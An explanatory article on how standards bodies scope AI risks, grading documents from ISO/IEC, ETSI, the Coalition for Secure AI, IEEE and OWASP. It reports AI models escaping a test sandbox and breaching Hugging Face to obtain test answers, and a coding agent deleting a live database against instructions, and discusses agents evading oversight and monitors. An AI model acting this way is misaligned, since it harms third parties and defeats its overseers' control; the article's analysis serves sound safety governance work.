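# How security standards bodies decide which AI risks are in scope

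## What standards bodies do and what "in scope" means

Standards bodies are organisations that draft, approve and publish technical standards, which are shared written rules for things that firms and governments would otherwise each do their own way, such as setting the width of a railway track or managing the risks of an artificial intelligence (AI) system. Some are international and have countries as members, some serve a single region or country, and many are groups that companies formed together. Many standards bodies now publish documents on AI. Each document covers only some of the risks of AI, and the risks it covers are "in scope".

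### Standards and consensus

The best-known definition of a standard comes from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). Their *ISO and IEC recommended practices for standardization by national bodies* (2019) defines a standard as a document, agreed by consensus and approved by a recognised body, that provides "rules, guidelines or characteristics for activities or their results" for common and repeated use. The purpose of a standard is "the optimum degree of order in a given context", which is vague enough to cover both screw threads and procedures for supervising AI agents.

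A standard differs from a company's internal policy, even one with the same contents, because a recognised body has approved it. Consensus is harder to define. ISO and IEC define it as general agreement, not necessarily unanimous, with no "sustained opposition" on substantial issues from any important group with an interest in the matter. The process must also try to consider every party's views and reconcile them.

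The *ISO/IEC Directives* (2026), the rulebook for ISO and IEC committees, set out how this works in practice. Objectors must state their view at a minuted meeting and keep to it. The committee's leaders then decide, case by case, whether the objectors are an important part of the interests concerned. If not, the leaders record the objection and carry on; if so, they must try in good faith to resolve it, but they need not succeed. Objectors have a right to be heard and to appeal, but no veto. So a person who wants a risk covered need not persuade everybody, and one company that wants it left out cannot block the text alone. But much depends on the chair, because when several large interests keep up an objection and a deadline is near, dropping the disputed clause will often look like the easiest way to finish.

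Using a standard is voluntary, as ISO/IEC note, unless a law or a contract cites it. The EU gives special legal weight to some standards, which it calls harmonised standards. How much companies want a standard depends on the problem it solves. Roberts and Ziosi, in *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?*, which draws on interviews with 50 AI standards experts, point out that standards for making things fit together need little outside pressure, because everyone gains a bigger market, as with a common rail gauge. Standards that limit harm to outsiders typically need regulation, reputation or commercial pressure to get companies to adopt them. Most standards on AI risk exist to limit harm, which is probably one reason people argue so much over what they should cover.

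### Who writes them

| Kind of body | Example | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| International | ISO/IEC JTC 1 | Joint committee of ISO and IEC on information technology. Its subcommittee SC 42 handles AI, and SC 27 handles security and privacy |
| European | ETSI; CEN-CENELEC JTC 21 | ETSI works on telecoms and digital technology, including AI security. JTC 21 writes AI standards, some of them to support the EU's AI Act |
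| National | INCITS (United States) | Writes US information technology standards and prepares US positions for JTC 1 |
| Consortium | OASIS | Non-profit whose members write standards. It also hosts the Coalition for Secure AI |
| Industry coalition | Frontier Model Forum | Group of leading AI developers that publishes guidance and technical reports |
| Government convener | NIST (United States) | Federal agency that brings companies and researchers together to produce voluntary guidance |

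Not all of these publish standards in the strict sense. Roberts and Ziosi reserve the term "international standard" for the output of bodies with formal consensus procedures and wide recognition from governments, above all ISO, IEC and the International Telecommunication Union. The political scientists Büthe and Mattli, whom they cite, use it for any rules by which expert bodies prescribe the quality or performance of a practice or product, whether in law or only in practice. This broader definition includes standards from business consortia and open-source communities.

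The narrow sense is simpler, but the wide one is closer to what an AI company deals with day to day. The Frontier Model Forum, the engineering consortium MLCommons and governments' AI safety and security institutes all publish guidance, benchmarks or reports that often serve the same purpose as a formal standard. Some of the experts whom Roberts and Ziosi interviewed blamed this overlap for the low take-up of international AI standards. A risk missing from every ISO document may still appear in a coalition's guidance, so whether a standard covers it can depend on which sense is meant.

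SC 42, created in 2017, is the central formal committee for AI in general. The American National Standards Institute runs its secretariat, and ISO lists Wael Diab as chair until the end of 2027. The post matters because much depends on the chair's judgment of whether there is consensus. Many other organisations, including ETSI, the European Commission and Consumers International, have liaison status, which lets them read and comment on SC 42's drafts but not vote. SC 42 and SC 27, the security subcommittee, also have access to each other's documents. The boundary between their work has needed attention for years. SC 42 set up a special group to work with SC 27 in 2019 and was still renewing it in 2023 (ISO/IEC JTC 1, 2024).

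### Three levels of scope

Whether a standard covers a risk depends on the standards body's remit, the project's scope statement, and the requirements in the finished text. Any of the three can leave a risk out.

ISO and IEC require every committee to have a scope, which they describe as a statement "precisely defining the limits" of its work. The scope helps people with a proposal find the right committee, prevents committees from duplicating work, and keeps them out of fields their parent bodies have not authorised. Exclusions go in a list that begins with the word "Excluded". Committees may leave out obvious exclusions, however, so a risk's absence from the list does not prove that the committee would accept it. Industry coalitions also write scopes. The Coalition for Secure AI, for example, names several kinds of AI risk that it excludes.

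ISO defines SC 42's scope as "Standardization in the area of Artificial Intelligence" and gives it two duties, to lead JTC 1's programme on AI and to guide other committees that develop AI applications. The scope has no exclusions. A subcommittee's scope must fit inside its parent's, so SC 42 must stay within information technology, but within that field it could in principle take up any AI risk.

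ISO/IEC's rules for committees that deal with products include a note on what it means for a subject to be in scope. If a document on the subject is needed, that committee and no other will write it, but the subject's inclusion doesn't mean that one is needed. A committee with a wide scope can therefore leave a subject alone, and may even get in the way of another committee that would work on it.

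A project is the work on one document. Every project has to fall within its committee's scope, and most are far narrower. When ISO and IEC revised their 1994 guide for national bodies in 2019, they gave it a scope clause. They explained that the clause defines the subject and the aspects covered, and so shows the limits of where the document applies.

A project's title can leave much of a risk out of scope without anyone having to decide that the risk is unimportant. SC 42's remit, for example, covers bias in every sort of AI system. In October 2021, according to ISO/IEC JTC 1, the committee agreed to ballot a project on treating unwanted bias, but the title confined it to "classification and regression machine learning tasks", which roughly means systems that sort cases into categories or predict a number. A chatbot that writes prose does not fit easily into either group. By the time the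 specification came out in 2024, most people meant chatbots when they talked about AI. Roberts and Ziosi remark that the specification does not specifically address large language models, the technology behind chatbots, and that this leaves it unclear whether it applies to them.

An SC 42 project on functional safety, approved in 2020, has similar limits. Its description covers using AI inside a safety function, using conventional safety functions to guard AI-controlled equipment, and using AI to design safety functions. Those categories suit a factory robot or a braking system, but an AI agent running uncontrolled in a company's computer network would be hard to fit into them.

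Finally, a project's scope may name a risk while the published standard requires nothing specific about it. Standards writers separate normative text, which sets the requirements a user must meet to claim conformity, from informative text, which only explains. Standards treat fairness, for example, in different ways. One ISO/IEC standard defines the concept, and another offers guidance on managing AI risks, including harmful bias. Roberts and Ziosi found that the International Telecommunication Union's AI standards mention fairness only in passing, in documents for particular sectors. A company could follow a terminology standard fully without testing any model for bias. Readers who want to know whether a standard covers a risk therefore have to check its requirements as well as its scope clause.

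### Four kinds of AI risk

Scope statements often depend on the kind of risk, and the different kinds are easy to confuse. A coding agent, an AI system that writes and runs software with little supervision, illustrates this.

- **Attack on the system.** An outsider hides instructions in a file, and the agent hands over its owner's passwords. *AI security risk* is the risk that someone attacks, steals or manipulates an AI system, or extracts data from it.
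- **Misuse.** The agent works as designed, and its user has it write ransomware.
- **Malfunction.** The agent misreads a request and deletes the wrong folder. There is no adversary, and the operator can see the mistake and correct it.
- **Loss of control.** The agent acts outside the limits its operators set, in ways they cannot readily stop or correct. An attacker may or may not have started it.

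Different risks need different safeguards. Protecting an agent from outsiders requires access controls and hardened software, while preventing misuse requires checks on users and on what the agent will agree to do. Better testing reduces malfunctions. An operator guarding against loss of control needs containment, monitoring and a reliable way to shut the system down. A document that covers attackers thoroughly may contain little guidance on those last three measures.

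Real incidents do not always fit neatly into one category. In July 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, reported that an unidentified AI agent had broken into its systems. OpenAI (2026) then disclosed that its own models had done this during an internal test of their hacking abilities. They had left the test environment and compromised Hugging Face's production systems to get the answers to the test. According to *When an AI agent escapes the sandbox* (2026), an analysis by the law firm HSF Kramer, OpenAI had reduced the models' usual refusals for the test but had neither told them to break in nor foreseen that they would.

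The incident is hard to classify as one kind of risk. For Hugging Face it was a break-in, and so a security matter. But AI security normally means protecting an AI system from an attacker, and here the AI system was the attacker. The incident partly resembles misuse, since OpenAI's staff had set the models, with their safeguards lowered, to find and exploit weaknesses. Still, misuse requires a person who uses the system to cause harm, and nobody had directed these models to attack Hugging Face.

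There is some support for calling the incident a malfunction. *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026), an entry in the OECD's AI incident monitor, attributes it to the system's "malfunction during testing". However, that explanation was written by an AI, does not represent the OECD's official view, and goes on to describe a failure of control and containment. "Malfunction" also seems the wrong word for models that were, if anything, too good at the task. It is more persuasive to place the fault in the laboratory. In *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot*, Kahn and Forlini (2026) quote the security researcher Jake Williams, who strongly suspected a control failure in OpenAI's test set-up.

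Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI testing organisation Apollo Research, told the same reporters that the incident should make people take loss of control seriously. Hobbhahn said that there was no human in the loop, nobody intended it, and it did real harm. The models certainly went outside the limits OpenAI had set, but it is less clear whether OpenAI could readily have stopped them. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) describes tens of thousands of automated actions over a weekend, and Hugging Face halted the activity on its own systems. OpenAI writes that its security team discovered the anomalous activity internally, but HSF Kramer reports OpenAI as saying that it became aware of the problem only after Hugging Face's disclosure. In that case, nobody at OpenAI could have stopped the activity while it was happening. Loss of control looks like the best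 fit, though in a limited form, because Hugging Face contained the intrusion and OpenAI has since deactivated the unreleased model involved.

Public institutions have not settled on one label either. Liu (2026), in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*, reports that by the end of September a US Senate subcommittee had held a hearing titled "Rogue AI" and an advocacy group had sued OpenAI under California's computer-access law. The suit in effect treats the event as trespass by OpenAI, which says the suit is without merit.

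How a standard labels a risk determines who has to do what. A standard on malicious attacks against AI systems might have helped Hugging Face defend its servers, but it would have required little of OpenAI, even though the models got out of OpenAI's test environment. A standard on misuse by customers would not have covered the event, because no customer was involved. Neither would a standard that applies only once a model goes on sale. Peter Wallich, formerly of the UK's AI Security Institute, told Kahn and Forlini that most existing AI regulation shares this gap because it does not cover models that companies use internally.

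Data protection law defines a breach by its effects. HSF Kramer concluded that under UK and EU rules a company must report an attack even if it had no human attacker. A personal data breach under those rules is a failure of security that leads to the loss, alteration or disclosure of personal data, or to unauthorised access to it, regardless of who or what caused the failure. An AI standard could define its scope the same way. A scope that covers "unauthorised access to other organisations' systems" includes access by an escaped model as well as by a criminal, while the wording "attacks by malicious actors" would probably leave out the model.

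## How to read a standard's scope for AI risks

Four questions bring out most of the differences in wording that decide whether a document covers a risk:

1. Does the scope name the risk, or exclude it?
2. Does the document assume that an attacker causes the harm?
3. Does it protect the AI system, or people outside it?
4. Do the requirements cover the risk even where the scope doesn't mention it?

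Small differences in wording can determine whether a risk is in scope. A list introduced by "such as" only gives examples, so a risk missing from it may still be in scope, whereas a closed list excludes anything not on it. Lists of exclusions often end with a catch-all phrase, which can exclude risks that nobody thought to write down.

Documents that assume an attacker rarely state that assumption. Readers can infer it from words like "adversary" and "compromise", and from the threat model, which is the set of assumptions about who might attack a system and how. If the threat model includes only hostile people, the document may offer little protection against an AI agent that causes damage without anyone directing it to. Some controls, such as access restrictions, work regardless of the cause.

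It also matters whom the document protects, because a secure AI system can cause harm. A model that no outsider can steal or manipulate may still write ransomware for a paying customer. In that case, the customer's victims need protection, and they may never have dealt with the developer.

In ISO, IEC and ETSI documents, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" marks a recommendation. A company can ignore a recommendation and still claim conformity. A requirement written for one risk may also cover another that is not named in the scope.

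The answers give each risk one of four grades. *Required* means the document obliges someone to do something that addresses the risk. *Named* means it identifies the risk or makes recommendations about it, but imposes no obligation. *Silent* and *excluded* have their ordinary meanings.

### The Coalition for Secure AI's charter

The Coalition for Secure AI's *OP Charter* is a good first exercise because its scope is short and has explicit exclusions. ("OP" stands for "open project", the type of group that OASIS hosts.) The charter dates from the coalition's launch in July 2024, when OASIS Open announced founding sponsors that included Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic.

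The charter calls its scope "broad by design". It covers building, integrating, deploying and operating AI systems securely, with the goal of reducing "security risks specific to AI systems". Then come examples:

- stealing the model
- data poisoning, which means tampering with the data that a model learns from
- prompt injection, which means slipping a model instructions hidden in the text it reads
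- "scaled abuse prevention"
- attacks that work out private information from a model, such as whether a particular person's records were in its training data
- extracting confidential information from the training data.

"Scaled abuse prevention" is probably a slip for "scaled abuse", the wording in OASIS Open's launch announcement, since prevention is not a risk. Neither document defines the term, but it most likely refers to people abusing an AI service in bulk, for instance through thousands of fake accounts.

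The exclusions are misinformation, hallucinations (a model's confident false statements), bias, hateful or abusive content, the generation of malware and phishing messages, and "other topics in the domain of content safety". The project "does not envision" these topics as being in scope, which leaves more room to add them later than the word "Excluded" that ISO and IEC use.

The charter names model theft and prompt injection, and it excludes at least one important form of misuse, getting a model to write malware. Biological misuse is harder to classify because the charter never mentions biology, but the catch-all exclusion of "content safety" probably covers it. That term usually means control over what a model will write or show, and if a model explains how to make a pathogen more dangerous, the harm comes from the content of the answer.

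Every risk listed as an example involves an adversary and threatens the model, its data or the service built on it. The charter is therefore a conventional security document on the second and third questions. It cannot *require* anything in the sense used here, because it sets limits for the coalition's own work and places no duties on AI companies.

The coalition's document excludes malware generation from its scope, but its second workstream is to develop a framework for defenders "to counter the offensive cybersecurity capabilities of current and potential AI models". That workstream covers the consequences of AI systems that are good at hacking, so it fits awkwardly with the exclusions.

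The two can be reconciled if scope depends on who has to act. The charter excludes stopping a model from writing malware, which is mainly its developer's job, but includes preparing for attacks by people who have such a model, which is everyone else's. This division of labour is coherent, although it leaves the work to the potential victims. A hospital, for example, could use the coalition's guidance to prepare for AI-written ransomware, but the guidance would contain no measures for the company whose model wrote it.

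Loss of control is neither listed as an example risk nor excluded. The argument for including it is that the scope is broad, the listed risks are only examples, and an agent acting outside its operator's limits is surely a security risk specific to AI. The argument against is that every example involves an attacker and "security" normally implies one. The argument for inclusion seems stronger, because nearly all the exclusions concern what a model writes, and an agent breaking into a server is not a content problem. But even if the scope allows members to work on loss of control, they have not agreed to do so.

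### What the coalition has published since 2024

The charter on the Coalition for Secure AI's website still has the original scope and three workstreams, but the coalition's *Mission and Scope* lists a fourth, on secure design patterns for AI agents. The coalition didn't need a new scope clause to add it, because the charter presented the first three as a starting point and the governing board can add others.

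Some of the planned work goes further than the 2024 wording suggests. The workstream for defenders is to produce recommendations for "preventing abuse of public LLMs" (large language models), which sounds much like preventing misuse. The workstream on governance proposes "responsible scaling policies", a term AI developers use for commitments to add safeguards as their models become more dangerous. These are only plans, however, and the Coalition for Secure AI's *CoSAI Year 2* (2026), a review from July, lists six recent publications, none with abuse prevention or scaling policies in its title. Their subjects include agents' identities, incident response and the sharing of responsibility between companies.

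The coalition has published more on agents. In September 2025, the Coalition for Secure AI (2025) announced that Google had donated data from its security framework, including a "Risk Map" of AI systems that lists 15 risks. Some of these, such as data poisoning and model theft, also appear in the charter, but others, including "Rogue Actions", do not.

Google's *Risks*, the list from the original framework, defines rogue actions as unintended actions by a model-based agent, "whether accidental or malicious". Accidental ones can come from mistakes in planning, reasoning or sensing the environment. The Risk Map therefore covers an agent that oversteps without any attacker involved, a case the charter never mentions.

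The word "malicious" could mislead here, because Google uses it for people who manipulate the agent, for example by prompt injection, and not for a model that pursues its own aims. An agent that deliberately conceals what it is doing, without anyone manipulating it, fits neither half of the definition well. Google also assigns responsibility for reducing the risk only to "model consumers", the companies that build products on models, and not to the model's creator. It suggests limiting the agent's permissions, giving the user control, and checking output.

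The Coalition for Secure AI's *Metadata Mappings* (2025), a technical guide to the map, classifies rogue actions in terms of attackers. It gives each risk an "access level", the minimum access an attacker would need. For rogue actions the levels are "agent", "api" and "external". The guide also files rogue actions under tampering and elevation of privilege, two categories from STRIDE, an older Microsoft checklist of threats to software. Accidents do not fit easily into these fields, because there is no option for a risk without an attacker. A company that used only these fields to plan its defences could overlook accidents, which are half of the definition.

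The map also covers some topics that the charter excludes. Its metadata list "fairness" as a possible harm from two of the risks, although the charter leaves out bias. Google's description of another risk on the map, insecure model output, gives the example of someone asking a model for a phishing email tailored to a particular target. That is misuse, and the charter excludes phishing content by name. But it is one example under a heading about unchecked output. No entry in the map deals with a person who uses a working model for a serious cyber or biological attack, so "silent" seems a fairer grade than "named".

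The coalition's July 2025 principles for agents are more useful for someone worried about loss of control. According to the Coalition for Secure AI's *Announcing the CoSAI Principles for Secure-by-Design Agentic Systems* (2025), agents should be under human governance, have strict limits on what they can access, and keep detailed logs of their plans and decisions. Designers should decide in advance how an agent will fail, for instance by halting. Part of the stated reason is that nobody can always predict an agent's path, so the limits have to contain "unexpected behavior or failure" as well as attacks.

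In its principles, the coalition prefers to reserve human review for unusual or high-risk events, rather than require it for every action, and to use AI systems to monitor other AI systems. It argues that approving every action would slow agents down and tire out reviewers until the safeguard became "security theater". This is a reasonable way to address fatigue, but it depends on the AI monitors detecting problems.

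The principles' grade on models that evade oversight is "silent", though it is a close call. The coalition advises companies to prepare procedures for "quarantining rogue agents", but the phrase comes in a sentence about moving faster than threat actors, which suggests it means agents that an attacker has taken over. The principles also mention Byzantine failures, an engineering term for failures in which a faulty component may send misleading signals to the rest of the system. An agent that deceives its monitors would fit that definition, but the coalition offers it as a general caution about design and never describes such an agent. Someone drafting a proposal for the coalition could still fairly cite the passage as a precedent.

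The coalition has since moved a little closer to the subject, publishing a post titled "Treat Your Agent Like an Insider Threat" in August 2026. The comparison fits because an agent, like an insider, already has legitimate access and may not need to break in.

### ETSI's baseline requirements

ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (EN 304 223, 2025) is a European standard with real requirements, so the fourth question matters much more. ETSI is strict about the verbs in its documents and allows "must" only in quotations.

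The scope clause describes the standard as setting baseline security requirements for AI models and systems, including generative AI, without naming particular risks. It treats "AI security" as a subset of cybersecurity. The purpose stated in the introduction is to protect AI systems from growing cyber security threats. These two passages suggest, mostly correctly, that the standard assumes an attacker and protects the system.

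ETSI's definition of "Affected Entities" includes people and technologies that may never use the AI system, but only one provision gives anyone a task concerning them. Under that provision, developers and operators *should* support Affected Entities during and after a cyber security incident.

Model theft is in scope under a provision on confidential data. A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, and anyone who copies them has in effect copied the model. Where the weights could be confidential, developers "shall put proportionate protections in place". "Proportionate" leaves the level of protection open, so a company could conform with safeguards that would not stop an attack by a capable state. The grade is still "required" because developers must protect such weights.

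Prompt injection shows why the definitions are worth reading. The term appears in the introduction but in none of the numbered provisions, so a search of the requirements would miss it. However, one provision requires developers and operators to make systems that withstand "adversarial AI attacks, unexpected inputs and AI system failure". The definitions describe an adversarial attack as an attempt to manipulate a model with specially crafted inputs, which covers prompt injection, so this risk is also "required".

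The same provision covers more than attacks, since unexpected inputs and system failures can occur without an attacker. Another provision also does this, and it is the closest the standard comes to covering an agent that exceeds its authority. It requires developers and operators to give an AI system that interacts with other systems only the permissions it needs to function, and to assess the risks of those permissions. This applies regardless of why an agent might abuse its permissions. For example, a coding agent that has no right to delete the customer database should be unable to do so, whether a hacker instructs it to or its own judgment is bad.

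"Required" is therefore the right grade for an agent that exceeds its permissions with no attacker involved. However, the provision limits what people give an agent, so it helps less when an agent finds a way around its limits, as OpenAI's models did in July 2026 when they left their test environment.

A third provision comes closer to that case. It requires developers to create dedicated environments for development and for tuning models, with technical controls that keep them separate. ETSI explains this as a way to keep training data inside those environments. It doesn't discuss keeping a model in, but a proper barrier would help with both. People could disagree about whether testing an unreleased model counts as "development". The scope clause adds another doubt, because the standard is not designed for academics whose systems are purely for research and "not going to be deployed". A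 company with an internal model might try to rely on that wording, even though it is not an academic. The requirement for security testing also applies only to models and systems that developers release.

The standard uses weaker verbs for a model that evades oversight. Designers *should* build in the capability for human oversight. If a company chooses to count oversight among its controls on a risk, it *shall* develop and maintain technical measures to make that oversight work. Operators *shall* log what the system and its users do, and *should* analyse the logs for unexpected behaviour, so an operator can conform to the standard without reading the logs. The standard also only recommends monitoring a model's internal states.

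All of these measures would help catch a model that was hiding something, but none mentions that possibility, and the parts most likely to catch it are optional. The grade is "silent", even though a company that followed every recommendation would be much better placed to catch such a model than the grade suggests.

The standard contains very little on misuse. It requires operators to provide guidance on appropriate use, and recommends that developers and operators make users aware of prohibited uses. Telling would-be attackers that attacks are prohibited is unlikely to deter them. No provision requires a developer to test whether a model could help with a cyber or biological attack, or to make the model refuse to help, so the grade is again "silent".

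Even a requirement worded with "shall" can leave operators plenty of discretion. Operators shall apply controls to the risks they identify, but they may take cost and their own "corporate risk tolerance" into account. Two companies could therefore run the same agent, contain it to very different degrees, and both conform.

### SC 42, ISO/IEC 27090 and IEEE P3395

ISO's description of SC 42's broad remit doesn't name any risks, so SC 42 is marked "silent" for every risk. The label means something different for ETSI, where it describes a standard's provisions for what a company has to do, because a remit only defines what a committee may work on.

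A committee's remit has no threat model or requirements to examine. Those exist only once there is a document, so anyone who claims that "SC 42 covers" a risk should be able to give the number of the standard.

People often cite ISO/IEC 27090, which OWASP's *AI Exchange Charter* calls simply "AI Security". (OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, is a non-profit community that publishes free guidance on software security.) The standard's title describes guidance on addressing security threats to AI systems. "Guidance" suggests that the standard sets no requirements, "threats" suggests attackers, and "to AI systems" suggests that the standard is about protecting the system.

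A standard's definitions and detailed clauses can cover more than its title suggests, as ETSI's do, so guesses based on titles are sensible but need checking. The name of ISO/IEC 27090 alone is not enough to judge what it covers. ISO charges for the full text of most of its standards but lets anyone preview the opening clauses, including the scope, on its website. It's a good habit to read the scope there before citing a standard.

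The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a professional association that also writes standards, has a project with a much more ambitious scope. IEEE's *Active PARs*, which lists its AI standards committee's authorised projects, includes P3395, a standard on safeguards and controls for AI models. Its scope covers AI risks "such as malicious use, AI race, organizational risks, and rogue AI's".

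The four terms come from research on catastrophic risk and are unusual in standards. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025), a review of such research, describes an earlier taxonomy with the same four categories in the same order. Since "malicious use" is listed separately, "rogue AI's" presumably doesn't mean AI systems directed by criminals. The most natural reading is a system that its operators no longer control. On that reading, P3395 is the clearest case of a standards project that names loss of control in its scope. The coalition's principles did not pair "rogue agents" with another term that clarified its meaning.

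P3395 therefore names misuse and a model that evades oversight. It is less clear whether it names an agent that merely exceeds its permissions, because such an agent may be clumsy rather than rogue. But the scope also includes a strategy for reducing risks from "the behavior of AI models", and exceeding permissions is a behaviour, so "named" seems right, though only just. The scope mentions neither model theft nor prompt injection, so both are "silent" for now, but its list is open and a later draft could include them.

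Naming such large risks in a scope is easier than writing requirements for them. An "AI race" is a situation among companies or countries, and it is hard to see what one developer would have to do to conform to a clause about it. P3395 is also still a draft, and it will set no requirements until IEEE publishes a finished text.

P3462, a project of the same IEEE committee, has a narrower scope. It recommends practices for developing, deploying and maintaining generative models with safeguards against child sexual abuse. It covers one form of misuse and protects children rather than the model's owners. By autumn 2026 it was on the agenda of IEEE's review committee, close to final approval, while P3395 was still in drafting. Projects with narrow scopes may well move faster, but two projects are too few to show this.

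### OWASP's list for agents

In December 2025, OWASP published a list of ten risks for AI agents, with input from more than 100 contributors. It describes these as the most critical security risks "facing autonomous and agentic AI systems" (OWASP, 2025). The word "facing" implies that the agent is under threat from outside.

The list itself is broader than that. Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario (2025) associate its tenth entry, "Rogue Agents", with "misalignment, concealment, and self-directed action" in *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, a launch post by leaders of the project. In that entry the agent itself is the source of the danger, whereas most of the ten entries concern attackers or bad components, such as poisoned memory and forged messages between agents.

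The entry's example is the "Replit meltdown", evidently the incident in July 2025 when Replit's AI coding agent deleted a customer's live database after the customer had told it to change nothing. No attacker was involved, so the entry covers an agent that oversteps on its own. "Concealment" also covers a model that evades oversight, more directly than anything in the coalition's or ETSI's documents.

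Others read the entry more narrowly. *Rogue agents*, a lesson from the security company Snyk, defines them as "malicious or compromised" agents that depart from their intended function or authorised scope. A compromised agent has an attacker behind it, and an agent that made an honest mistake is neither malicious nor compromised. The lesson also discusses harmful behaviour that emerges over time through steps that each look reasonable, which can happen without an attacker. The account by Sotiropoulos and colleagues deserves more weight because Sotiropoulos chaired the work on the list. But a company that learned about the entry from a training course could conclude that preventing rogue agents mainly means keeping hackers out.

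OWASP's labels can mislead a reader who searches by keyword. Prompt injection is first on the list, but under the name "Agent Goal Hijack". "Tool Misuse" might seem to mean people misusing AI, but it covers agents that use legitimate tools destructively. The ten risks do not include theft of the model or a person directing a working agent to attack somebody else.

A risk's absence from an OWASP top ten is only weak evidence that OWASP considers it out of scope. The contributors may have ranked it eleventh or thought it belonged on another OWASP list. A risk's presence on the list doesn't oblige anyone to act. OWASP offers mitigations for each entry, and a customer could write the list into a contract, but the list by itself is advice, so the highest grade it can get is "named".

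### Coverage compared

| Document | Model theft | Prompt injection | Misuse for cyber or biological attack | Agent exceeding its permissions, no attacker | Model evading oversight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coalition for Secure AI, charter | Named | Named | Excluded | Silent | Silent |
| Coalition for Secure AI, Risk Map | Named | Named | Silent | Named | Silent |
| Coalition for Secure AI, agent principles | Silent | Named | Silent | Named | Silent |
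| ETSI, EN 304 223 | Required | Required | Silent | Required | Silent |
| ISO, remit of SC 42 | Silent | Silent | Silent | Silent | Silent |
| IEEE, P3395 (draft) | Silent | Silent | Named | Named | Named |
| Sotiropoulos and colleagues, OWASP list for agents | Silent | Named | Silent | Named | Named |

The grade of "excluded" for the charter is the least exact of these, because the coalition helps defenders prepare for AI-assisted attacks. But people who want a standard on misuse usually want developers to prevent it, which the charter doesn't cover.

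Five of the seven security documents in the table address an agent that oversteps without an attacker's involvement, and ETSI has binding provisions that bear on this risk. This is perhaps because limiting permissions is ordinary good practice in security, and it also restricts an agent that oversteps, whether or not an attacker is the cause.

Of the seven documents, only the IEEE draft and the OWASP list name the risk of a model evading oversight, and a company cannot yet be out of conformity with either. Only the IEEE draft names misuse. The seven are not a representative sample, and many other standards and company policies exist. But anyone who expects a general AI security standard to cover these two risks should check its text before relying on it.

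The grades also roughly indicate how much a standard would have to change to cover a risk. ETSI could require analysis of logs for unexpected behaviour by changing "should" to "shall" in an existing provision of its standard. A requirement to test models for their usefulness in biological attacks would need a new provision, and probably an argument about whether the subject belongs in a cybersecurity standard.

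## Choosing a body and getting a vote in it

Someone who wants to close a gap in the standards first has to pick a body to approach. Suppose a small non-profit wants developers to test whether their models evade oversight. It could go to SC 42, ETSI, JTC 21 (the European AI committee), the Coalition for Secure AI or the Frontier Model Forum. These bodies differ in remit, speed, openness, technical expertise and legal weight, and none does well on all five.

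SC 42 has the widest remit, because its scope excludes nothing about AI. ETSI treats AI security as part of cybersecurity, so a proposal about what agents may access would fit there more easily than one about biological weapons. JTC 21 is less suitable for a proposal about frontier models. The European Commission asked it for standards on the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems, a category that includes many uses of AI in workplaces, schools and critical infrastructure. The Act leaves general-purpose models to a separate code of practice, according to *Bias baked in* (2025), an investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying. Anyone proposing a standard for frontier models at JTC 21 would therefore first have to argue that it is in scope. The same proposal would be in scope at the Frontier Model Forum, whose mission is the safety and security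 of the most advanced models. The Forum names chemical, biological, nuclear and advanced cyber threats among its main concerns.

JTC 21's standards carry the most legal weight because, once the Commission cites them, companies that follow them get a presumption of conformity with the Act. SC 42's standards do not have this effect by themselves, whether they set requirements or only give guidance (*AI Agents Under EU Law*, 2026). The paper also compares three cybersecurity documents, from ISO/IEC, ETSI and CEN-CENELEC, which overlap in subject but differ in legal basis and force. A clause on limiting an agent's permissions could be advice in one, a voluntary requirement in another, and a way to show compliance with the law in a third.

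Formal bodies are slow. ISO standards take 18, 24 or 36 months, according to Roberts and Ziosi, and projects often overrun. ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42's *Resolutions taken during the 14th SC 42 Plenary* (2024) lists five projects given extra time or a longer timetable at that one meeting. JTC 21 is also late, and in early 2026 the European Commission wrote that it was concerned about the delay and might issue its own guidance to fill the gaps. Industry coalitions can publish faster because they need fewer people to agree.

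They also tend to know more about frontier models. The experts Roberts and Ziosi interviewed said that OpenAI and several other advanced AI companies were largely absent from formal standards work. These companies have not traditionally taken part and have little reason to start, since a chatbot works well without a common standard.

A non-profit can approach more than one body, and the order may matter more than the choice of body. The sponsors of an OASIS open project can decide when to submit approved work to ISO, IEC or the International Telecommunication Union, so a group could get a text agreed in the coalition and later seek formal status for it. ISO/IEC has special procedures for texts written elsewhere, which are open to safety groups and everyone else. Roberts and Ziosi warn that these procedures are still slow compared with AI development, and that their lighter scrutiny makes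 corporate capture easier.

### What formal bodies do well

Roberts and Ziosi used fairness in large language models as a test case for whether formal standards bodies can deal with advanced AI. They interviewed 50 people, including standards writers, people in competing consortia, and users of standards in government and business. They wanted this mix because standards writers have an interest in promoting their own institutions. Because they chose interviewees for variety, the results are good evidence of what the problems are but not of how many experts hold each view.

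The interviewees generally thought international standards could help, and credited the formal bodies with good reputations and robust procedures. They also described four problems. The first was that few organisations use the international AI standards, although ISO/IEC 42001, on managing AI within an organisation, has begun to gain users. Certification might encourage more organisations to adopt the standards, but language models change so often that a certificate could soon be out of date.

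Civil society groups, small companies and countries in the Global South also struggle to find the time to participate. One interviewee estimated that a newcomer needs more than 18 months to become comfortable with the process. Another contrasted well-paid specialists who spend 80 hours a week on standards for big technology companies with civil society experts who can barely manage five.

Fairness also involves values, but standards committees expect members to argue on technical grounds. Laws also differ between countries. Under the US "four-fifths rule", a group's selection rate may indicate discrimination if it is below 80% of the most favoured group's rate. An interviewee said that using a standard built on this rule would be illegal in the UK. One ISO/IEC report avoids the difficulty by treating bias as a special case of inaccuracy and not dealing directly with fairness.

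The last problem was slow progress, which efforts to widen participation had made worse. Newcomers who could not regularly attend meetings reopened questions that the others had nearly settled. Making standards work more inclusive can therefore conflict with making it faster.

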